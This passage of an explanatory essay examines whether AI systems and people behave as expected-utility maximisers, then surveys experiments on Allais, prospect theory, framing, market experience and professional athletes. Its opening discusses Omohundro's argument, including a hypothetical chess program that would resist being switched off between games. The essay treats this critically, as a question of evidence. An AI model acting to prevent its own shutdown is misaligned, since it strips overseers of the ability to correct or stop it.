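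Shah objected that many people predict their laptops best by imagining that the machine wants something, which is no reason to fear that laptops will take over the world. The objection holds if "best" means easiest for a particular person. Program length depends less on who is predicting, but it does depend on the programming language. Changing the language changes all such lengths by at most a fixed amount, but for a simple system that amount may be large enough to change whether the system is best predicted as wanting something.

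More than one short utility function may fit the same behavior. "Win the game on the board" and "win as many games as possible" lead to the same moves in every game a chess program has ever played, but only the second gives the program a reason to prevent someone from switching it off between games. Ordinary chess programs, which can beat any human, behave as we would expect from the first. A preference for short functions therefore rules out the robot's list but doesn't settle which short function a program has, which is the question that matters most to Omohundro's argument.

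### Choices the system has not yet faced

We could tell the two chess functions apart by putting the program in a situation where they lead to different actions. The same method works on the robot. If it were maximizing arm swings, it would try to pull free when we held its arm, and it would protect its battery. It does neither and keeps sending signals to its motor until the battery runs out, so it isn't maximizing swings.

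This test can refute only a utility function that someone specified beforehand. The universal construction covers every possible history, including those in which someone is holding the robot's arm. So after the test we can always say that the robot was maximizing u, which gives a point for sending signals to a motor that can't move.

We can also keep the original utility function by attributing different beliefs to the robot. Perhaps it does want to swing its arm, and believes that sending more signals is the best way to break free. Hausman's point about Romeo applies here too. If we can attribute any belief to a system, we can reconcile almost any behavior with almost any goal. So we also have to say what the system knows and have evidence for it, such as correct answers to questions about how its motor works.

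A thermostat shows that a system can pass some of these tests and fail others. It turns up the heating when we open a window, as something that wanted a warm room would, but it lets the room freeze if we put a candle under its sensor. We can predict it well by treating it as a maximizer of warmth as long as the sensor and the room are at the same temperature.

### What the claim needs before it predicts anything

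To get a prediction from the claim that a system will maximize utility, we have to say which outcomes the system cares about, describing them broadly enough that the same outcome can occur more than once. We also have to say which outcomes it prefers and what it believes about how to bring them about, and assume that its preferences and our way of dividing up the outcomes won't change during the test. An economist who studies food purchases does most of this by listing the goods and prices and assuming stable tastes. The assumptions may be wrong, but with them in place, the shopper's purchases can contradict the claim.

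For an AI system, each of these additions is a factual claim that needs its own evidence. If developers train a system on long tasks and reward only the final result, that is some evidence that it will come to care about results, because wandering in circles would have lowered its score. It is weaker evidence about how far ahead the system looks, or whether it cares about anything outside its tasks. Katja Grace's argument that incoherent systems come under pressure to become coherent is also a claim about real systems, so it needs evidence too. Someone who expects the chess machine to resist being switched off has to show that it cares about games it has not started, understands what the switch does, and will use this knowledge when it isn't playing chess.

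## How do people depart from expected utility theory?

Experiments with gambles give us most of what we need to test whether people maximize expected utility. The outcomes are sums of money, the experimenter states the odds, and almost everyone prefers more money to less. We don't need to know a person's utility function, because some pairs of choices don't fit any utility function.

### Allais's tickets and Ellsberg's urn

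The lotteries that Maurice Allais constructed in 1953 are the best-known example. In a common version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prize depends on which option they chose beforehand:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
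| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B, because they don't want to risk a certain million. But they choose D over C, because a 10% chance of winning feels much like an 11% chance and $5 million is a lot more than $1 million. Let u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of $1 million and $5 million, and give "nothing" a utility of 0, which the theory permits because the zero point is arbitrary. Then:

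A over B: u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.89·u(1), so 0.11·u(1) > 0.10·u(5)

D over C: 0.10·u(5) > 0.11·u(1)

The two lines can't both be true. Tickets 12–100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so the independence axiom requires people to ignore them when choosing within each pair. Leonard Savage himself chose A and D at first. After arranging the prizes in a table like this one, he decided he had made a mistake and switched to C, whereas Allais thought the axiom was wrong.

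The pattern also appears with smaller sums. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979 that 82% of their participants would take 2,400 Israeli pounds for sure over a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. But 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. The questions were hypothetical, and 2,400 pounds was a little less than a typical family's monthly income.

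In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that are inconsistent with any assignment of probabilities. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather win a prize if the ball drawn is red than if it is black, but would rather win if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. If b is their probability of black, the first preference implies b < 1/3, while the second implies 2/3 > 1 − b, so b > 1/3. People seem to prefer bets whose odds they know, and Savage's theory rules out that preference.

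### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people's choices between bets can contradict the prices they put on them. They offered people pairs of bets with similar expected values, one fairly safe and the other a long shot. A typical pair from later experiments is a 35/36 chance of winning $4 (otherwise losing $1) and an 11/36 chance of winning $16 (otherwise losing $1.50). Many people choose the safe bet but name a higher price for the long shot when asked what each bet is worth to them.

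Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $6. She then prefers the safe bet to the long shot, values the long shot the same as $6, prefers $6 to $3.50, and values $3.50 the same as the safe bet. Her preferences run in a circle, like those of the traveler in the money pump.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott wrote that their 1979 experiments were meant to discredit this work as applied to economics. They listed 13 possible explanations for the reversals, including weak incentives, confusion, and that the experimenters were psychologists, whom participants might suspect of deceiving them. They designed their experiments to rule out most of these, but the reversals remained. People who had chosen the safe bet priced the long shot higher in about 70% of cases when real money was at stake, compared with 56% when it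 was not. The pattern was too lopsided to come from random mistakes, because the opposite inconsistency, choosing the long shot and pricing the safe bet higher, occurred in only 13% of cases with real money and 11% without.

In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman concluded that only about a tenth of the reversals came from circular preferences. In nearly two thirds, people had priced the long shot too high, judging by their choices between the bet and sums of cash. One plausible reason is that people naming a price start from the $16 prize and don't adjust enough for the odds.

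### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 and revised it in 1992. It keeps the idea of a weighted average but changes both the utilities and the weights. A *value function* v assigns values to gains and losses relative to a reference point, such as what the person has now. The function typically flattens as gains or losses grow, and it is steeper for losses. Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that losses count about 2.25 times as much as gains. A *weighting function* w replaces each probability with a decision weight. A chance p of getting x, and otherwise nothing, has the value w(p)·v(x).

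The weighting function does most of the work in data that Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, analyzed. In an earlier experiment, 179 students in Zurich had stated the smallest sure payment they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries. Fudenberg and colleagues used the formula

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

and estimated δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.525. Their value function was almost a straight line, so we can treat it as one here. For a 10% chance of $25, the weight is 0.149/(0.149 + 0.946) = 0.136, and the lottery is worth 0.136 × $25, or about $3.40. The same calculation for three other lotteries completes the pattern:

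| | Expected value | Prospect theory |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning $25 | $2.50 | $3.40 |
| 90% chance of winning $25 | $22.50 | $15.30 |
| 10% chance of losing $25 | −$2.50 | −$3.40 |
| 90% chance of losing $25 | −$22.50 | −$15.30 |

Someone with these values would pay extra for a lottery ticket and for insurance, since both concern unlikely events. They would take $16 for sure over a 90% chance of $25, but would risk a 90% chance of losing $25 to avoid losing $16 for sure. Tversky and Kahneman called this the fourfold pattern.

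The weights also account for the choices Allais noticed. The weight on a chance of winning rises by 0.15 when the chance goes from 99% to certainty, but by less than 0.005 when it goes from 33% to 34%. So people give up a little money to eliminate the last 1% of risk, but won't give up the same amount to raise their chance from 33% to 34%.

Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 questions in 2020 with 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing little besides the currencies. The results held for 94% of the questions, though many effects were smaller than in the original. Both studies asked about hypothetical money, so the replication shows how widely people give these answers but not what they would do with their own money.

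### A small bet and an absurd one

Economists usually explain reluctance to gamble by saying that an extra dollar matters less to someone who is richer. In 2000, Matthew Rabin proved that this can't be why people turn down small bets.

Suppose a woman would reject a bet with equal chances of losing $100 and gaining $110, however rich she is, and that an extra dollar never becomes more valuable to her as she gets richer. Let r be the utility she would lose if she lost $100.

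1. Because she rejects the bet, gaining $110 adds at most r to her utility.
2. She would reject it again if she were $110 richer. So another $110 adds at most (10/11)r, the $110 after that at most (10/11)²r, and so on. However much she gains, the total can't exceed r/(1 − 10/11), which is 11r.
3. For losses, the same reasoning works in reverse. The first two losses of $100 cost her at least r each, the next two at least 1.1r each, and the next two at least 1.21r each. A loss of $1,000 therefore costs at least 2r(1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + 1.1³ + 1.1⁴), or about 12.2r.

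She would therefore reject an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining a billion dollars. Few people would reject that bet, though many would turn down the small one. Rabin also derived extreme conclusions from the weaker assumption that a person rejects small bets within a limited range of wealth.

Prospect theory easily explains why people turn down the small bet. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, losing $100 outweighs gaining $110 however rich the person is. A defender of expected utility can also assign utilities to gains and losses instead of to total wealth, since the axioms don't specify what the outcomes are. But then a person's choices may depend on whether we describe the same final wealth as a gain or a loss, and economists who apply expected utility theory to saving or insurance usually assume that only final wealth matters.

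### How much do the theories predict?

A theory can fail to predict choices between Allais's lotteries and still predict well elsewhere. To judge its predictions, we also need to know how accurate any prediction could be. People price the same lottery differently, so a rule that uses only the prizes and the odds can't predict every price correctly.

Fudenberg and colleagues therefore compared each theory with two benchmarks. The first was the rule that people price a lottery at its expected value. The second was a table of the average answer for each lottery, which predicts about as well as any rule of this kind can. They fitted every rule on part of the data and tested it on the rest. The average squared error was 103.8 for expected value and 65.6 for the table. Expected utility theory reduced the error to 99.7, which is 11% of the table's improvement over expected value. Prospect theory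 reduced it to 67.4, which is 95% of that improvement.

Did prospect theory do so well because people really behave that way, or because it could have fitted almost anything? To find out, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, generated 100 sets of random answers. The only restrictions were that a lottery's price had to lie between its two prizes, and that better lotteries could not get lower prices. They then fitted the theories to these answers as well. For lotteries with gains, each theory achieved the following share of the possible improvement over expected value:

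| | Real answers | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 18% | 19% |
| Prospect theory, weighting function only | 91% | 51% |
| Prospect theory, both functions | 95% | 71% |

Some of prospect theory's success therefore comes from its flexibility. The value function adds four points on real answers and twenty on random ones, so most of what it adds here is the ability to fit random answers. The weighting function deserves more credit. Expected utility theory fits people's answers no better than it fits random ones.

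The comparison may be unfair to expected utility, however. The formulas printed in both papers use a lottery's expected utility as its predicted price, without converting it back into money. If the utility of z dollars were √z, the formula would price a sure $100 at $10. This forces the fitted utility function to be nearly straight, so the theory's predictions can hardly differ from those of expected value. The missing conversion may also explain why the value function in the earlier example was nearly straight.

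We can also reduce a theory's flexibility by taking its parameters from the literature instead of fitting them. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, took plausible values from a 2025 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) and applied them to lotteries from the same Zurich experiment. Prospect theory kept 66% of the predictive success it had when fitted, expected utility kept 85%, and a third theory, in which people anticipate disappointment, kept only 3%. Restricting the parameters also made prospect theory exclude much more conceivable behavior, and neither rival predicted better or excluded more. This is a better defense of prospect theory than its 95%, because Einsiedler did not fit the parameters to the answers.

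In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues published a larger experiment, with nearly 10,000 different pairs of gambles. They used neural networks to search for the best utility function for expected utility theory, and the best value and weighting functions for prospect theory. Prospect theory predicted people's choices better. But a network that wasn't constrained by either theory did better still, largely because it could let a gamble's value depend on the alternative. Both theories give a gamble the same value whatever the alternative is.

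A flexible model that predicts well in one setting may do badly in another. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) fitted models to some groups of participants and used them to predict how other groups would price lotteries. It divided each model's error by the smallest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted to the new group. For prospect theory, 90% of these ratios were between 1.02 and 2.62. For a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, 90% were between 1.02 and 6.42, although it predicted slightly better than prospect theory within most groups.

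The random forest's disadvantage disappeared when all the groups had priced the same lotteries, so its problem was unfamiliar lotteries rather than unfamiliar people. A theory that is wrong in detail gave more reliable forecasts for new lotteries because it limited what the model could learn from the particular lotteries in the first sample.

### Is prospect theory another "as if" model?

Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer complained in 2010 that behavioral economists had kept the method they criticized. Someone who literally followed prospect theory would have to transform every payoff and probability, then multiply and add the results, which is more work than calculating expected utility. Berg and Gigerenzer saw little evidence that anyone does this. They also objected that behavioral economists added parameters to utility functions, which makes old data easier to fit, but too rarely tested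 their models on new data.

Tests such as Einsiedler's partly answer the second objection, because they don't fit the parameters to the answers they predict. The first objection remains. It matters because, as with Friedman's firms, we can't tell when the formula will stop working if we don't know what people are doing when they choose.

In 2006, Gigerenzer and two colleagues proposed that people may choose between gambles using a procedure they called the priority heuristic. When two gambles offer gains, a person first compares their smallest prizes and takes the gamble whose smallest prize is larger if the difference is at least a tenth of the largest prize. Otherwise they compare the chances of getting the smallest prize and take the gamble with the lower chance if the difference is at least ten percentage points. If that doesn't settle it, they take the gamble with the larger top prize.

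In Allais's example, the smallest prize is $1 million for A and nothing for B. The difference is more than $500,000, a tenth of the largest prize, so the person takes A. The smallest prize is nothing for both C and D, and its chances of 89% and 90% are too close to decide the choice, so the person compares the largest prizes and takes D. The heuristic predicts both common choices without using weights or utilities.

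The priority heuristic shows that a simple procedure can produce Allais's pattern, though not that people use this one. But it also predicts that people will take a 35% chance of $10 over a 20% chance of $1,000. Its inventors recommended it for hard choices, in which the expected values are close, but critics have found that it gets some of those wrong too.

Simple rules can also work well. In 2009, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 methods for choosing an investment portfolio with the rule of dividing money equally among the available assets. No method consistently beat equal division across seven datasets. The methods would do better if investors knew the true average returns and risks, but investors have to estimate them, and the errors outweigh the gains from optimizing. With 25 assets, the standard method would need about 3,000 months of past returns to outperform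 equal division. So an investor who skips the calculation may depart from the textbook without losing anything.

### The same pattern without risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, questioned whether the fourfold pattern has much to do with risk. He described a lottery as 100 boxes, of which, say, 90 contained $25 and 10 contained nothing. In the ordinary version, a computer opened one box at random and paid its contents. In the "mirror" version, it opened all 100 boxes and paid the total divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain. Someone who values the mirror at anything but $22.50 is simply making a mistake. (*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) extends these tasks to AI systems.)

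Participants undervalued this mirror and overvalued the one with only 10 full boxes, as they had with the lotteries. The fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong with mirrors as with lotteries, and the extra weight on losses was about 80% as strong. People who made larger errors with mirrors also departed further from expected value with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what prospect theory describes is a reaction to the difficulty of working out what a lottery is worth.

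Uri Simonsohn and three colleagues reanalyzed his data, and Simonsohn reported on the blog Data Colada that 75% of participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among those who made none, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. About 21% of all participants valued a clearly better option below a worse one, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

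Confused people can price options in the way prospect theory predicts. If someone picks a price between $0 and $25 at random, they will probably overprice an option worth $2.50 and underprice one worth $22.50. Wu (2025), *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, summarizes the four researchers' revised critique, which argues that such noise can also explain why errors with mirrors and lotteries were correlated.

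In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) responded that he had used the questions to train participants, who made fewer errors as they went along. He also showed that even among people who had answered every question correctly, the average valuation of every mirror was wrong in the direction of prospect theory. About three quarters of all deviations went in that direction. But his reply doesn't rule out the critics' explanation, because careless answers would mostly go in that direction too, and a minority of careless people can shift an average without changing the median.

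A better test is to ask people to choose between, for example, $2.50 for sure and a 10% chance of $25. Random answers would then split about 50:50, so they can't produce the fourfold pattern. The results so far conflict. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose almost identically with mirrors and lotteries, while Simonsohn cites one by George Wu in which they treated the two very differently. Misvaluation seems likely to inflate the pattern in pricing tasks, but it's too early to say that it explains all of it.

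### When the wording decides

Another result from Oprea's experiments holds whoever is right about the mirrors. In most of the experiments, participants chose between the lottery and each sure amount on a rising list. In one variation, they stated a price instead. This change affected valuations about four times as much as removing the risk. The fourfold pattern appeared under both methods, but stating a price made it stronger at high probabilities and made people weigh losses less heavily.

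A change of wording can even reverse the majority's choice. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When one program would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. When the certain option was described as 400 people dying, only 22% chose it, although the outcomes were the same. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, reports that the effect remains when both options are described fully and in matching terms. This suggests that it doesn't depend only on incomplete descriptions, such as "200 saved", which people may read as "at least 200 saved" because it leaves out the other 400.

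We can therefore predict some departures from expected utility theory by knowing only the odds and prizes. When the experimenter states the odds, people tend to give extra weight to certainty, as in Allais's lotteries, and to prefer known odds to unknown ones. They usually overprice small chances of a prize and underprice large ones, whatever the reason. Exact weights and prices generalize less well because they change with how people are asked. The extra weight people give to losses is also less settled than its fame suggests. *Three Theories of Choice and Their Psychology of Losses*, a review by Tomás Lejarraga and Ralph Hertwig, describes growing evidence against treating it as a fundamental regularity.

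How a question is asked affects which of two bets someone favors and whether they will gamble to avoid a loss, but expected utility theory treats it as irrelevant. People tend to put a higher price on the long shot but pick the safe bet when asked to choose between the two. These effects are regular enough to forecast, but only if we know how the question will be asked.

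## When do experience and incentives bring people closer to the theory?

Most participants in these experiments had little money at stake, no practice, and no way to find out that they had contradicted themselves. Defenders of the standard model have long replied that people do better when a decision matters and they have made it many times. Researchers have tested this by raising the stakes, giving people practice, making inconsistency expensive, and studying professionals at work.

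### Larger stakes

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, recruited 1,236 college students in Nairobi. Each student worked on one type of problem for no reward and then on another type with a bonus for a correct answer. The bonus was randomly set at up to $1.30 or up to $130, and the larger amount was more than a month's income.

All the problems had correct answers that people often miss. In one, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. Students had to estimate the probability that a woman with a positive test has cancer. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer and 80 of those test positive, but so do about 950 of the other 9,900, so the answer is 80/1,030, or about 7.8%. Most people give a much higher number because they neglect how rare the disease is. To earn the bonus, a student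 had to come within two percentage points of the correct answer.

Students offered the large bonus took about 40% longer, so they were probably trying harder. But 40% to 90% of their answers were still wrong, depending on the task. Only one of the six tasks, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers, showed a significant improvement over students offered $1.30. The sample was large enough to rule out improvements of more than 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task. Enke and colleagues also asked 68 people who knew experimental economics to predict the results. On average, they expected performance to improve by 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one.

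The most likely explanation is that effort helps people who would otherwise give the first answer that comes to mind, but not people who don't know how to solve the problem. Among students offered the same bonus, those who spent longer on a problem were hardly more accurate. Outside the laboratory, someone with a month's income at stake could ask for help or take a course, and the experiment didn't measure how much that would improve their answers.

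Stakes have a larger effect when people already understand the problem. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. The second player can easily see how much money they would lose by rejecting an offer. People often reject small offers as unfair, but Enke and colleagues cite several experiments in which behavior moved towards what the theory predicts for selfish players when the sums were large.

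### Practice in a market

The economist John List tested the effect of trading experience at a sports memorabilia show. He gave each of 148 people one of two baseball souvenirs, chosen at random, and then offered to exchange it for the other. About half should accept, whatever their tastes. If 70% prefer the first souvenir, for example, then 70% of those given the second should swap, as should 30% of those given the first. In most experiments of this kind far fewer people swap, as if owning a thing made it more valuable to them. Economists call this the endowment effect, and prospect theory's explanation is that people count giving up the item as a loss.

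In List (2003), *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, about 45% of the 74 professional dealers swapped, but only 23% of the 74 ordinary visitors did. Among the visitors, 47% of the 30 who traded most often swapped, compared with 7% of the other 44.

Perhaps people who don't get attached to their belongings are simply more likely to become traders. To address this, List arranged for people to gain trading experience they would not otherwise have had, both in the same article and in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (List, 2011). He concluded that experience alone can eliminate the effect.

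Experience trading cards also seemed to help people with other goods. List (2004), in *Neoclassical Theory Versus Prospect Theory*, studied more than 375 people at a memorabilia market, using mugs and chocolate bars. Inexperienced visitors behaved as prospect theory predicts, while very experienced ones behaved much as standard theory predicts. List found that experienced traders differed mainly in being more willing to give up what they had. But it took about eleven or more trades a month to make people indifferent to whether they had started with a mug or a chocolate bar.

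Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"*, separated uncertainty about which item one would rather have from uncertainty about trading itself, such as whether the other side is hiding something. In their experiment, some participants had to give away what they owned in a series of exchanges, and afterwards they no longer showed any reluctance to trade. An ordinary market doesn't force anyone to trade, so people who are wary of trading can stay away and never learn that it would have been fine. This may be why the reluctance takes so long to fade.

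Market experience may also make choices more consistent in the sense of GARP. In *Bounding the Impact of Market Experience on Rationality*, List and Millimet (2005) tested more than 380 people aged 6 to 18 and arranged for some to gain experience in a market. In a later article, *The Market*, they reported on more than 800 participants and concluded that market experience made preferences more consistent.

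Other mistakes persist despite practice. List found in 2002 that even professional card dealers sometimes valued a set of cards less when it included extra cards. A year later, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found that an arbitrary number could still influence how much people would accept for a good after several rounds of trading. So we can't assume that a market that has removed the endowment effect will also remove other errors.

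### Making inconsistency expensive

The woman who chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot is vulnerable to a money pump. An experimenter can sell her the long shot for $6, exchange it for the safe bet, which she says she prefers, and then buy the safe bet back for $3.50. She agrees to every step and ends up with no bet and $2.50 less than she started with.

In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) put participants through a losing cycle of trades if their choices between bets contradicted the prices they had given. Participants who repeated the mistake faced another losing cycle. According to Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, the participants quickly learned to give answers that the experimenters could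 not exploit. They also avoided the mistake with pairs of bets they had not seen before.

In *Rationality spillovers* (2003), Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found that the lesson people learned from losing money to money pumps carried over to hypothetical lotteries, where nobody could lose money. These included lotteries over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People became consistent mainly by putting lower prices on the long shots. In 2007, Cherry and Shogren got similar results just by explaining money pumps with made-up examples.

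These people may have learned something narrower than consistency. After the training, they also tended to put lower prices on other unlikely prizes, even when there was no second bet to compare them with. A rule such as "don't pay much for a long shot" would explain this and prevent most preference reversals, but it would not help the traveler whose preferences among three cities are circular.

Real markets seldom punish people in this way. Loomes and colleagues point out that ordinary people meet an obvious money pump mostly in confidence tricks, and protect themselves with simple habits such as ignoring unsolicited offers. Markets usually punish only some errors. Suppose the highest bidder for a mug wins it and pays the second-highest bid. A woman for whom the mug is worth $5 bids $8. She learns from her error only if the price she pays is between $5 and $8. If the second-highest bid is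 $7, for example, she pays $2 too much and has a reason to bid less next time. If it is $4, she gets a bargain despite her error, and if somebody else bids $9, she pays nothing.

People can also appear to be learning when they are only copying. In repeated auctions, participants tend to move their bids towards the last price, even when it has no bearing on what the item is worth to them. If the second-highest bid sets the price, that price is above most bids, so bids drift upwards. If the second-lowest offer sets it in a selling auction, offers drift downwards. The gap between buying and selling prices then shrinks, although nobody has discovered their true preferences. Jack Knetsch, Fang-Fang Tang and Richard Thaler showed in 2001 that the same tendency could widen the gap. In ten-person auctions for coffee mugs, they set the price at the ninth-highest bid or ninth-lowest offer. Bids fell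 and offers rose as people gained experience.

Loomes and colleagues therefore designed repeated markets that controlled for such copying and had no money pump. The gap between buying and selling prices still shrank, but preference reversals did not disappear. In an earlier experiment by James Cox and David Grether, the usual lopsided pattern of reversals did vanish after five rounds of an auction. But participants had also moved their prices towards earlier market prices, which would lower their prices for long shots in particular.

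### Penalty kicks and tennis serves

Professional athletes have practiced for years, care about winning, and find out at once whether they have succeeded. A soccer penalty is also simple enough for game theory to make an exact prediction. The ball reaches the goal so quickly that the goalkeeper has to pick a side at about the moment the kicker does. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta collected 1,417 penalties from European professional games for an article published in 2003. Kickers have a natural side, to which they shoot better, and they scored this often:

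| | Keeper dives to the natural side | Keeper dives to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to the natural side | 69.9% | 92.9% |
| Kick to the other side | 95.0% | 58.3% |

A kicker who always chose his natural side would soon face goalkeepers who always dived there, and would score only 69.9% of the time. He does best against an alert opponent by choosing his natural side with a probability p that leaves the goalkeeper nothing to gain from favoring either side:

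69.9p + 95.0(1 − p) = 92.9p + 58.3(1 − p)

This gives p = 36.7/59.7, or 61.5%. The kickers actually chose their natural side 60.0% of the time. By the same reasoning, goalkeepers should dive to that side 58.0% of the time, and they did so 57.7% of the time. Palacios-Huerta also found no detectable pattern in kickers' choices from one penalty to the next.

Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Tim Groseclose had studied 459 penalties in the French and Italian leagues a year earlier. The theory implies that a kicker should score equally often in each direction he uses, since otherwise he should use the better one more. Chance could explain any differences they found in scoring rates between left, middle and right. But most players take few penalties, so tests on individuals could easily miss departures from the theory, and averages across players can hide mistakes that cancel out.

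Tennis provides more data per player. In 2001 Mark Walker and John Wooders examined serves in ten important matches, dividing the points into 40 groups by server and side of the court. The server's chance of winning the point differed significantly between serves to the left and to the right in only one group, when chance alone would produce about two. However, the players switched direction too often for their choices to be random. Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and Wooders later used nearly half a million serves from over 3,000 matches and found that men's results were very close to the theory and women's somewhat less so. Higher-ranked players came closer than lower-ranked ones.

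Other professionals in similar situations do worse. In 2009, Kenneth Kovash and Levitt analyzed more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 plays in American football, and concluded that pitchers threw too many fastballs, that football teams passed too rarely, and that both were too predictable. One possible reason is that these decisions are harder to judge, because the effect of one pitch or play depends on what happens afterwards, while a penalty ends in a goal or a miss.

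### Putts and taxi shifts

Golfers get immediate feedback, but many still appear to be loss averse. In professional stroke play, the player with the fewest strokes over the whole tournament wins, so every stroke counts the same. Each hole also has a "par", the number of strokes a good player should need, and one stroke under par is a "birdie". Devin Pope and Maurice Schweitzer compared putts for par with putts for birdie in a 2011 study of more than 2.5 million laser-measured putts. Golfers holed birdie putts about two percentage points less often than par putts of similar difficulty. They seemed, Tiger Woods included, to treat a missed par as a loss and to putt more cautiously when only a gain was at stake.

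The mistake adds about one stroke per tournament to a golfer's score, which can mean losing a lot of prize money. Professionals don't correct it, partly because it is hard to detect. A golfer sees whether each putt drops, but not the small change in his chances. If he holes about half his putts, he would need roughly 5,000 of each kind, all equally difficult, to distinguish a two-percentage-point difference from luck. Golfers also have no opponent trying to exploit the habit. A penalty taker who favors one side will score less often once goalkeepers notice, whereas the loss from cautious putting stays small enough to overlook.

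Taxi drivers are a similar case but harder to judge, because economists have disagreed about whether they make the mistake at all. New York drivers who lease a cab for a shift can choose when to stop. They can earn more for the same total hours by working longer on busy days and going home early on slow ones. In 1997, Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Thaler analyzed trip sheets for about 1,800 shifts in three samples. In two of the samples, drivers worked significantly shorter hours when their hourly earnings were higher. Inexperienced drivers behaved roughly as if they stopped once they reached a fixed daily income.

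Suppose a driver stops work each day once he has earned $200. He works 10 hours on a day that pays $20 an hour and 8 hours on a day that pays $25, so he earns $400 in 18 hours. Working 8 hours on the slow day and 10 on the busy one would have earned him $410. The target costs him $10 over two days, which he could easily fail to notice given the ordinary variation in his hourly pay.

The 1997 result was also open to a statistical objection. Hourly earnings are a day's income divided by the hours worked, so a trip sheet that overstates the hours makes the day look both longer and worse paid. Recording errors alone can therefore produce the pattern. Camerer and colleagues tried to correct for this by using other drivers' earnings on the same day. In 2005, Henry Farber studied records from 21 drivers and found that when they stopped work depended mainly on how long they had worked, rather than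 on how much they had earned.

Farber returned to the question in 2015 with electronic records of every New York taxi trip from 2009 to 2013. Drivers generally worked longer when earnings were higher, whether or not they could have expected the increase. New drivers who responded less to earnings were more likely to leave the job, and those who stayed responded more strongly as they gained experience. So practice seems to have improved their decisions, although part of the difference between new and experienced drivers comes from who quit. In 2021, however, Neil Thakral and Linh Tô reported that drivers were more likely to stop working after earning more than usual, especially if they had earned the extra money recently. The average driver is closer to the standard theory than the 1997 study suggested, but may still have something like an earnings target.

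People came closest to the model when they made the same kind of decision many times, quickly saw the result, and bore the consequences of their own mistakes. The penalty takers and the people in Chu and Chu's experiment had all three advantages. The Nairobi students had only the financial incentive. Golfers and taxi drivers get constant practice and bear the consequences, but their feedback is too noisy for them to see a small error clearly. These studies differ in many other ways, and nobody has varied all three conditions in one experiment, so we can't say how much each contributes.

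### Do professionals take the skill with them?

In a study published in 2008, Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij tested whether soccer players would also play well in a laboratory. Spanish professionals played two card games in pairs for money. One game had the structure of a penalty kick. In the other, each player chose one of four cards, and under the theory, players should choose the joker 40% of the time and each of the other cards 20%. The professionals did better than university students. They came very close to the predicted frequencies in both games, and the order of their choices showed no obvious pattern.

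If this is right, the players had learned something general about being unpredictable. But Levitt, List and David Reiley (2010) did not find the same ability when they tested American professional soccer players, world-class poker players, professional bridge players and students on such games. None of the groups was generally close to the theory's predictions. The poker players' results are particularly hard to reconcile with the claim that the skill transfers, because poker players make their living partly by being unpredictable at cards. Levitt, List and Reiley thought the most likely explanation was that the professionals could not apply their skill in an unfamiliar setting.

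Wooders reanalyzed the Spanish data the same year and found that they fit the theory less well than the averages implied. Professionals who had played a card too often in the first half of the experiment tended to play it too rarely in the second, whereas random choices would not depend on earlier ones. The professionals' overall frequencies were also too similar to one another, since random play would have produced more variation. On these measures, the students' play was closer to the theory. The Spanish players may have been aiming for the right proportions, which takes some skill, but an opponent who noticed them compensating for earlier choices could have exploited the pattern.

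The successful cases of transfer involve tasks that resemble the original one. List's card traders went from exchanging cards to exchanging mugs. The participants in *Rationality spillovers* still had to price a safe bet and a long shot, though the prize was now a bear. By contrast, the laboratory game shared only its mathematics with the poker players' work. We can therefore reasonably expect a person who does well in one task to do well in others that look similar to that person and penalize the same mistakes. We have much less reason to expect consistent preferences in everything else the person does, since a dealer who has learned to swap a mug may still pay less for a larger set of cards.

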